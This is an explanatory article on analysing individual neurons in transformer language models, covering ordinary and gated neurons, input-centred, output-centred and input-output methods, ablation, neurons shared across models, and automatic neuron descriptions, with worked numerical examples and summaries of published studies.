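# Input-centred, output-centred and input-output analyses of individual neurons in language models

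## What is a neuron in a language model, and what are the three ways to analyse it?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. A neuron is one of the smallest parts of a layer. It compares the model's current state with a fixed pattern and, depending on how well the two match, adds a second fixed pattern to that state. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) worked with 98,304 neurons in one copy of GPT-2 medium, a small model by today's standards. Researchers study neurons one at a time because some have a function that a person can describe, such as responding to medical text. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

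### What neurons read from and write to

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, so whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later component writes its opposite.

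A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). Attention brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons.

Before the MLP reads the stream, the model normalises a copy of it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by its length, multiplies it by the square root of the number of dimensions, and then scales each coordinate by a learned factor. Doubling the whole stream therefore doesn't change the neurons' input, which depends only on the stream's direction. The neurons write to the original, unnormalised stream.

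After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the further the final stream points along a token's vector, the higher that token's score as the next token. A neuron can therefore raise or lower a token's score by adding a vector that points along or against that token's vector. Vocabulary projection multiplies a neuron's output weights by W_U to show which tokens they favour.

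### The ordinary neuron

An ordinary neuron has two weight vectors, both fixed once training ends. The reading weights, w_in, determine what it responds to, and the output weights, w_out, determine what it adds. For a normalised stream x, the neuron adds

f(w_in·x + b)·w_out

to the residual stream. The dot product w_in·x multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. It is large when x points along w_in, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The bias b is a learned number that shifts this sum up or down. The function f is the activation function, and its result is the neuron's activation, the single number that scales w_out.

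In a simple example, the stream has two dimensions, the neuron has no bias, and there is no normalisation. The activation function f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If x = (2, 1) and w_in = (1, 0), the dot product is 1×2 + 0×1 = 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. With w_out = (0.6, 0.8), the neuron adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the stream becomes (3.2, 2.6). If the stream were (−2, 1) instead, the dot product would be −2, the activation would be zero, and the stream would not change.

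The same reasoning holds when normalisation is put back, but the amounts change. RMSNorm (with its learned factors at 1) turns (2, 1) into about (1.26, 0.63), so the activation falls to about 1.26 and the stream ends near (2.76, 2.01). Whatever the text, this neuron can only move the stream along (0.6, 0.8), and the input determines how far.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the direction a neuron writes matches the direction it reads. It is the dot product of the two weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Both weight vectors in the example have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6. The neuron therefore writes partly in the direction it reads and partly in a new one.

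The output of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a fixed bias vector in some models. Because the contributions are added, we can analyse each one separately.

### The gated neuron

GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, the models behind much of the older work on neurons, have ordinary neurons. Most newer open models do not. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out MLP layers in which each hidden unit multiplies two readings of the stream together. A gated neuron of this kind has two vectors of reading weights, w_gate and w_in, and adds

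Swish(w_gate·x)·(w_in·x)·w_out

to the residual stream. Swish, also called SiLU, is the function t/(1 + e^(−t)). For large positive t it is close to t and for large negative t it is close to zero, which makes it look like a smoothed ReLU. But it dips below zero on the negative side, to a minimum of −0.278 near t = −1.28. The design with Swish goes by the name SwiGLU. GeGLU puts GELU in its place, a similar curve with a shallower minimum of −0.170.

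Shazeer tested these layers on a model that fills in missing stretches of text. A gated layer needs three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut the number of hidden units per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. After full pre-training, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU, compared with 1.677 with ReLU. He offered no explanation for the improvement, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

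The gain was large enough for gated neurons to be widely adopted. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined twelve gated models in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Those from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families use SwiGLU, and the Gemma models use GeGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM also uses SwiGLU.

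Gating complicates the analysis of a neuron, because the gate term and the linear term can each be positive or negative. Four cases follow for a SwiGLU neuron:

| w_gate·x | w_in·x | Swish(w_gate·x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | +1.76 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.76 | −1.76 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.27 | +0.27 |

A ReLU neuron can only add w_out to the stream or stay off, whereas a gated neuron can add or subtract large multiples of it. The sign of the activation doesn't identify the case, since it is positive in both the first and last rows, which come from opposite readings of the stream. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so whether a gated neuron's w_out points towards a token or away from it means little unless one also knows w_in.

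Rounding the last two rows of the table to zero is often harmless for a single neuron, but these small values can add up across the thousands of neurons in a layer. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, call a gate closed when w_gate·x is zero or negative, and found 62% to 83% of gates closed at a token across ten gated models. If w_out points roughly the same way as w_in, the neuron adds more of what w_in reads when its gate is open and subtracts a little of it when the gate is closed. For example, with a gate reading of −1 and a linear reading of 2, the two-dimensional neuron has an activation of −0.54 and adds about (−0.32, −0.43), which takes away some of the first coordinate that it read. Summed over a layer, such subtractions made up at least 59% of a general effect in which gated MLPs write against whatever they read. Averaged over directions, that effect was 15% to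 46% of the size of what was already there.

In a more direct test in the same paper, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of Swish. Before this, the cosine similarity between what one layer added to the stream and what the next layer added was −0.184, averaged over a range of layers. Afterwards it was +0.021, while the same extra training with Swish unchanged left it at −0.170. The change also increased the model's loss by 0.165 nats.

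*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), on the other hand, describes negative gate values as uncommon in most neurons and gives an example from Gemma 3 4B. The remark comes in a discussion of large positive and negative activations, so the two papers may describe different tokens. A closed gate multiplies the linear term by at most 0.278, so large activations will mostly come from open gates even if closed gates are more common.

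Papers also differ on which number they call a gated neuron's "activation". *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the gate value alone, Swish(w_gate·x). *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the product of the gate value and the linear term. The product corresponds better to an ordinary neuron's activation because it scales w_out. The gate value alone doesn't distinguish the first two rows of the table.

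### Three questions about one neuron

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a paper on a tool for browsing gated neurons, divides the study of single neurons into input-centred, output-centred and input-output analysis.

Input-centred analysis is the study of what makes a neuron activate. Researchers usually run the model over a large collection of text and keep the passages on which the neuron activates most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

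Output-centred analysis examines what a neuron does once it is active, that is, which next tokens it makes more or less likely. The output weights alone can partly show this. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used weights to identify a neuron that lowers the probability of years, meaning whole numbers between 1700 and 2050.

Input-output analysis tests whether a neuron writes more of the direction it reads, the opposite direction, or an unrelated one. The main tool so far is the cosine similarity between the neuron's reading and output weights. An ordinary neuron has one such cosine, while a gated neuron has one for w_in and another for w_gate.

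Input-centred analysis shows that the two-dimensional ReLU neuron activates when the first coordinate of the stream is positive. Output-centred analysis shows that it pushes the stream in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Input-output analysis compares its input and output directions, which have a cosine of 0.6.

The three categories separate research questions more clearly than papers. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, appear under both input-centred and output-centred analysis. They also computed the cosine similarity between input and output weights in GPT-2, but largely left it uninterpreted. Gerstner and Schütze's main example of input-output analysis is their own earlier paper, so one might suspect that they created the category to fit a single method.

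There is a good argument for keeping input-output analysis separate. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, observe that no measurement that uses only the reading weights or only the output weights can detect how the two are paired. If the output weights were shuffled among the neurons of one layer, every neuron in that layer would still have the same activation for the same incoming stream, and the collection of output vectors would be unchanged, but the layer would compute something different.

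The three kinds of analysis also differ in how much data and computation they need. Input-centred analysis requires running a model on a dataset. For GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze ran a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model over slightly more than 20 million tokens, which took about five days on one high-end graphics processor. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens. Output-centred and input-output analyses need neither text nor model runs when they work from the weights, which is how Gerstner and Schütze could classify every MLP neuron in twelve models. The results then don't depend on the choice of text. However, weights alone don't show how often a neuron activates on real text, or which of the four sign combinations it is usually in. Some input-output work therefore does run the model. Oh and colleagues, for example, average what a neuron responds to over actual inputs before comparing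 it with what the neuron writes.

### Testing whether a neuron matters

A neuron may activate on medical text even if the model's predictions on that text don't depend on it. To test whether they do, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation while the model runs and observe the effect on the output. Researchers usually do this by ablation, which fixes the activation at a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which often disrupts the model less, because 0 is an unusual value for a neuron whose activation is normally 0.5. A related method, called counterfactual ablation or activation patching, inserts the neuron's activation from a different, chosen input.

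*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the three ablation methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using the 0.1% of neurons that appeared to contribute most to each type of task. With every method, accuracy on a task fell more after ablating the neurons selected for that type of task than after ablating those selected for another type. Counterfactual ablation caused the largest drop, since the inserted value steers the model towards a wrong answer rather than only removing information. Because the size of the drop depended on the method, effect sizes from papers that ablate differently are hard to compare.

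Such tests can follow any of the three analyses. After an input-centred analysis finds a neuron that activates on medical text, a researcher can ablate it and measure the model's predictions on medical text. In an output-centred analysis, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their weights feed into five induction heads, which are attention heads that help the model continue a sequence it has already seen. Mean-ablating the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% of the benefit the model gets from this repetition. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of the same size. The ranking identified the right neurons, but the effect was spread over hundreds of them, so ablating only the first few would have had almost no effect.

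Ablation is too coarse for input-output analysis because it removes the neuron's whole contribution, not just the relation between what it reads and what it writes. Oh and colleagues instead reversed the output weights of neurons that write against the direction they read, which shifted the model's predictions towards common tokens.

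## Which inputs activate a neuron?

The basic procedure of input-centred analysis has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text (a corpus).
2. Record the neuron's activation at every token position.
3. Keep the examples with the strongest activations.
4. Look for a pattern that these examples share, such as a word, a topic or a grammatical form.
5. Test the pattern on new text.

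Each example is a prefix, a stretch of text that ends at the token where the neuron activates. The neuron can respond to anything in the prefix, not only its last token, because attention has already brought in information from earlier positions.

Recall and precision summarise the results of the test in step 5. Recall is the share of the pattern's occurrences on which the neuron activates, and precision is the share of the neuron's activations that fall on the pattern. Suppose the new text contains 100 French tokens, and a neuron thought to detect French activates on 90 of them and on 30 tokens in other languages. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 90/120 = 75%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.82 here.

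Studies differ mostly in what they do with the recorded activations. The 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium produce almost ten trillion activations on 100 million tokens, too many for anyone to read. Some studies have a person read only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. Others compute statistics over the whole corpus, such as how often a neuron activates and on how many different tokens. Probing instead starts from a feature, meaning a property of the text that people can recognise and label, and searches for the neurons whose activations best predict the label.

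### Reading the strongest examples

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares an MLP layer to a memory made of keys and values. On this view, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output weights are a value that favours certain next tokens.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) examined which inputs activate neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. It sampled 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 of the model's 65,536 in total. For each sampled neuron, it computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then read these prefixes, described every pattern that occurred in at least three of them, and labelled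 each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic).

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often ended in the same word. One neuron in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, and a neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

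Geva and colleagues checked the difference between layers without relying on human judgement. For each of 1,600 neurons, they removed the first, the last or a random token from each of the top 50 prefixes and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but the effect of removing the last token was smaller in the upper layers. We would expect this if neurons there respond to the topic of a passage rather than its final word.

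The study is good evidence that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly have recognisable things in common, but much weaker evidence that a neuron represents only one thing. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests that a neuron responds to several things, although some of those patterns may overlap. The criteria were also lenient, since a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes and only one person annotated each neuron.

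The 25 prefixes are also a tiny fraction of the inputs that activate a neuron. In the same model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron is active on at least a tenth of all positions. In a corpus of 100 million tokens, that would be at least ten million activations, nearly all of them weaker than the ones the annotator reads.

### Counting activations over a whole corpus

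In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is exactly zero unless the neuron is active. The researchers used all of a neuron's activations but recorded only whether each was zero. They loaded one layer at a time, which let them run the main experiments on a single graphics processor.

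In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning that they never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Dead neurons were common in the first half of the network and absent from the second half, and larger models had more of them. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron that responds only to a very rare phrase would also look dead in this test. They suggest that early layers process a limited number of simple patterns, such as words, so a large model has enough neurons for some to respond to only one pattern each.

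Their second result supports this. They searched the first half of the network for token detectors, which are neurons that activate on a few particular tokens whatever the context. They began with neurons for which five or fewer tokens accounted for at least 95% of activations. From those tokens, they kept the ones that activated the neuron at least 95% of the time. They counted the neuron as a detector if the remaining tokens still accounted for 95% of its activations. The test therefore requires both high precision and high recall, which the top examples alone cannot establish.

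The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, well under 1% of its neurons. Most of these detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. No single layer of this model covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000.

Voita and colleagues also looked at which tokens the detectors' output weights favour. A neuron that detects "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and suppresses "weather" itself. For over 80% of detectors, the output weights point away from the tokens that activate the neuron. They concluded that the model actively removes information about the current token as it moves towards predicting the next one. They based this conclusion on the weights and didn't ablate the detectors to test it.

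Some neurons depend on where a token is and hardly at all on what it is. To find them, Voita and colleagues computed the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active:

I = (1/T) · Σ_p [ f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, f is its average over all positions, and T is the number of positions, 2,048 in this study. If a neuron is active half the time at every position, every logarithm is zero, so I is zero. If it is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second, I is log 2, or about 0.69.

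They kept neurons with I above 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is active 66% of the time in the first half of a text and 34% of the time in the second half would just pass, so the threshold includes neurons whose activity depends fairly loosely on position as well as those with strict positional patterns. In the second layer of the smallest model, for example, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals, each shifted relative to the others, and together they cover every position. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more rely less on such strictly positional neurons, and the largest models have only neurons with broader patterns, such as being active early in a text.

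A person reading the top examples of a positional neuron would find no common word or topic and might conclude that the neuron is uninterpretable. Voita and colleagues took these neurons as evidence against a general key-value account of MLP layers, since they respond to position rather than to a pattern in the text.

Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons and did not show the same specialisation on a few tokens. It is also the only one that normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP block, so a small design choice may change how neurons activate. The method is harder to apply to most newer models, which lack ReLU's exact zeros. With GELU or Swish, a researcher has to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active, and a gated neuron needs separate lists for its most positive and most negative activations.

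### Starting from a labelled feature

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons from a layer. They first picked the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with and without the feature, then searched among these for the best k. With k = 1, the result is the single neuron that best predicts the feature. They probed for over 100 features, including languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

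A probe's quality depends on its labelled data, and on the counterexamples as much as the examples. A probe meant to find a neuron for politicians may instead find one for people in general if the counterexamples are random words, or one for anything political if they are only other people's names.

The proportion of counterexamples matters too. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations on real text, and most of the rest were section headings.

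For example, suppose a neuron activates on 95% of title tokens and 1% of all others. In a dataset with 100 of each, it has 95 correct activations and 1 false activation, which gives an F1 score of 0.97. In ordinary text with 100 title tokens and 19,900 others, it has 95 correct activations and 199 false ones, so its precision is only 32%.

Probing failed more seriously on compound words. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 pairs such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They found many neurons in early layers that distinguished a pair almost perfectly from its individual words, but on a wider corpus the same neurons activated on many unrelated phrases. Looking only at the top examples would not have revealed this either. For one neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in ten billion tokens were German words beginning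 with "Schönhe", although it also activated on "prime factors" and many other phrases.

These neurons can still be useful to the model in combination. Three of them in one layer activate on "social security", but their other triggers differ, so the sum of their activations separates that phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. This is an example of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons.

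The best candidates for neurons with a single meaning were context neurons, which respond to the kind of text the model is processing and are mostly in the middle layers. In the one-billion-parameter model, one such neuron activates on the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages. Others respond to French or to US patent documents.

Gurnee and colleagues tested several of these neurons by zero ablation. Predictions became worse in the relevant context and stayed nearly the same elsewhere. The size of the effect varied widely between models. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

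Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have proved that any neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also activates on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stay inactive in code comments. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that no sample contains it.

Precision and recall help to refine a description that fits a neuron poorly. In the largest model, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron that activated on all of them but also on neighbouring prepositions. A probe for verbs found a neuron that activated on most verbs but not on passive ones.

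Probing can miss neurons as well as misdescribe them. Sparse probing selects the smallest set of neurons that predicts the label, so it can leave out a neuron that carries much the same information as one already in the set.

### Do other models have the same neurons?

A description of one neuron is more useful if it also applies to neurons in other models. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether neurons in one GPT-2 model have counterparts in others, without describing the neurons. They compared five models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, and looked for pairs of neurons across models that activate on the same inputs.

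They ran all five copies on 100 million tokens and computed the Pearson correlation between each neuron in copy a and every neuron in the other four. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relation. For each neuron in copy a, they then took the neuron with the highest correlation in each of the other copies.

A high best match is not enough, for two reasons. The maximum over tens of thousands of candidates is likely to be fairly high by chance. Two layers could also contain similar information without having similar neurons. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with random mixtures of them, and found the best match among the mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two, averaged over the other copies:

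ϱ_i = (1/|M|) · Σ_m ( max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij )

M is the set of other copies, and |M| is the number of them, here four. For each copy m, ρ_ij is the correlation between neuron i and that copy's neuron j, and ρ̄_ij is the correlation between neuron i and random mixture j. If the best matches average 0.80 and the best mixtures average 0.25, the excess correlation is 0.55.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a cut-off they do not claim is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met it, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The copies of each model differed only in their random initialisation, which favoured finding universal neurons, so most neurons seem to depend on chance in training.

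The gap between the two GPT-2 models may arise partly because larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small.

A universal neuron usually had a good match in all four other copies, at a similar depth. Its values before the activation function were mostly negative with occasional large positive ones, as we would expect of a neuron that stays off until one particular thing appears. The values of the other neurons were close to a normal distribution.

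### What the shared neurons respond to

To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token as having or lacking some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains:

1 − [ (1 − β) · Var(v | no) + β · Var(v | yes) ] / Var(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, β is the share of tokens with the property, and the two terms in the brackets are the variances among tokens without and with it. A neuron that always has activation 1 on digits and 0 elsewhere scores 1. A neuron whose activations have the same distribution in both groups scores 0.

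The most common family was unigram neurons, which respond to one word or part of a word and lie mostly in the first two layers. They resemble the token detectors in OPT, but some distinguish a whole word from the same string inside a longer word. The family includes alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. These exist for 18 of the 26 letters.

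Previous-token neurons, such as the one that responds after a comma, are most common in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0). Position neurons cluster in layers 0 to 2, which agrees with Voita and colleagues' findings in a different family of models. Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or verb forms and occur at all depths. Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, including medical text, non-English text and places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Prediction and suppression neurons are easier to recognise from their output weights.

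Many of these neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. But few pairs have almost identical weights, so the apparent duplicates may respond alike to common inputs and differently to rare ones. They may also make independent errors that partly cancel when the model adds their outputs.

The families describe only the universal neurons, and that description is incomplete. An automatic test can only find a property that somebody thought to label, and thinking of what to label is hardest for semantic neurons.

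### How shared neurons change with training and model size

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the same correlation test to five GPT-2 small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of their training. They used 5 million tokens and the same cut-off of 0.5, but compared models in pairs instead of averaging over all of them. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then to 5.71%. Most of the rise must therefore have happened before the first measurement, so the measurements don't show how these neurons first appear.

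The share of neurons counted as universal depends more on the choice of cut-off than on the stage of training. At 75% of training, 11.33% of neurons pass a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41% pass 0.6. The trend over training is similar at all three cut-offs. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point in training were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers the figure was above 90%.

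Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons to zero and found a large change in the model's predictions, especially for those in the first layer. They report that ablating all the non-universal neurons changed very little. If so, about 95% of the MLP neurons hardly matter, which is hard to believe without a replication. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, as the earlier GPT-2 study found, so ablating one probably removes more from the residual stream than ablating an average neuron. A fairer comparison would match the two groups for number, layer and weight size.

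All of these GPT-2 models are small. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for shared neurons in Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families and ran them on about 10 million tokens. Two neurons, one from each model, match if each is the other's most highly correlated partner. They call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons.

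Different model families split text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up position by position. Dravid and colleagues cut the text only where both models have a token boundary, and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece. If one model splits a word in two and the other doesn't, the whole word becomes one piece for both.

The number of Rosetta neurons grew with the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share would fall to between a third and a half of its earlier value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, which suggests that the growth comes from what the models learned and not from having more neurons to match.

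This only partly agrees with the earlier comparison of GPT-2 small and medium. In both cases, the proportion of neurons that are shared falls as model size increases. But the number of universal neurons in GPT-2 also fell, from about 1,530 to 1,253, whereas the newer result would predict an increase of 60% to 100%. The two criteria are quite different, since a Rosetta match needs no minimum correlation, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

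Dravid and colleagues attribute the growth to competition for neurons. In their mathematical model, a network represents more features than it has neurons, and a feature's importance is proportional to r^(−β), where r is its rank and β is greater than 1. The network reduces its loss most by giving the most important features neurons largely to themselves and making the rest share. The number of well-separated features then grows in proportion to N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The observed exponents would require β to be between about 1.4 and 2. Measuring β independently would be a good test of the explanation.

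This kind of matching can fail for gated neurons. Two gated neurons that differ only in the signs of both w_in and w_out do exactly the same thing, but their activations have a correlation of −1, so a search for the highest correlation would miss them. Qwen2.5 is gated, so its count of shared neurons could be too low if the matching used the full activation rather than the gate value alone. Using only the gate value would avoid the problem but leave out the linear term.

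The inputs that activate the shared neurons also change with model size. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 strongest examples for each Rosetta neuron in the Pythia models and sorted them by type of document. In larger models, code and mathematics appeared more often relative to their share of the corpus, while general prose and conversation appeared less often. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the shift wasn't due to larger models seeing more code. Other neurons showed no comparable shift.

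They also used the activation of a Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. It reached an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.06 for random selection and 0.09 for a non-Rosetta neuron that also responds to JavaScript. They then continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on the functions each method selected. Perplexity on new JavaScript code (lower is better) was 3.02 with the Rosetta neuron's selection and 3.01 with the correct labels, compared with 3.59 with random selection. This is a stricter test than reading top examples, because it uses the neuron to rank a whole collection that the researchers had not used to find it. But it compares only one neuron of each kind, so we can't tell from it how many Rosetta neurons are this precise.

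## How far can a description of a neuron's activating inputs be trusted?

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an expert describing neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by hand took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing all 458,752 of the model's neurons would take about 27,500 hours. A language model can do the same job for a few cents per neuron, but someone still has to check whether its descriptions are right.

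### How a language model writes and scores a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees excerpts that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, sees the description and some text, but not the activations. It predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
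3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "Wednesday" and 0 on every other token, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to days of the week. In a test text of five tokens that includes "Wednesday" and "Thursday", the real activations are (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the simulator predicts (10, 10, 0, 0, 0), which gives a correlation score of 0.61. If Wednesday is the only day in the text, the predictions match the real activations and the score is 1, even though the description is still too broad.

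Most of the GPT-2 descriptions scored badly, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that about 5,203 of 307,200 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting. A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the simulator applied a good description badly, or that the neuron responds to too many things for any short description to fit.

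### What raised the scores

Choi and colleagues changed the procedure in several places. They give the explainer 10 to 20 excerpts with the most activating tokens highlighted, because writing a number after every token breaks up the text and led to lower scores. The explainer writes 25 candidate descriptions, and a simulator picks the one that best predicts the activations on other excerpts. The simulator is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they trained for this task, and they had also trained the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on the best descriptions from an earlier round. The whole database cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron.

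Choosing among candidate descriptions helps because their scores vary widely. For one neuron, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the lowest-scoring one mentioned technical information and official documentation.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's descriptions. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise each description to improve its score, which made the expert's average hard to beat.

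The absolute scores depend heavily on the simulator. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted but not trained as a simulator, scored the same descriptions, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Changing the simulator moved the score by more than 0.2, several times the gap between the explainer and the expert. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their trained simulator may have learned links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't recognise. The automatic descriptions scored higher than the expert's with both simulators, so that ranking is more believable than the value 0.61. We also can't compare 0.61 with the earlier 0.151, because the model under study, the text and the simulator all differ.

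### The pattern depends on the corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for patterns in the same BERT model on four corpora. BERT is an older language model that reads a whole sentence at once. Its last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers that researchers often use to represent the sentence. The study's "neurons" are the coordinates of that vector, not hidden units of an MLP.

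The sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 followed a different pattern in each corpus. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they were about historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who used only one of these corpora would have had a clear description and no reason to doubt it.

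The same was true of other coordinates. For each of 25 randomly chosen coordinates, two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of the ten sentences with the highest values. Both found one in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora.

The annotators also looked at 33 random directions, each of which mixes all 768 coordinates. They agreed on a pattern in 82% of these, so finding a pattern in a coordinate is not evidence that it is more meaningful than a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar vectors, and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close neighbours, and they share a topic whether or not the direction represents it. Some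 annotators also found patterns much more readily than others.

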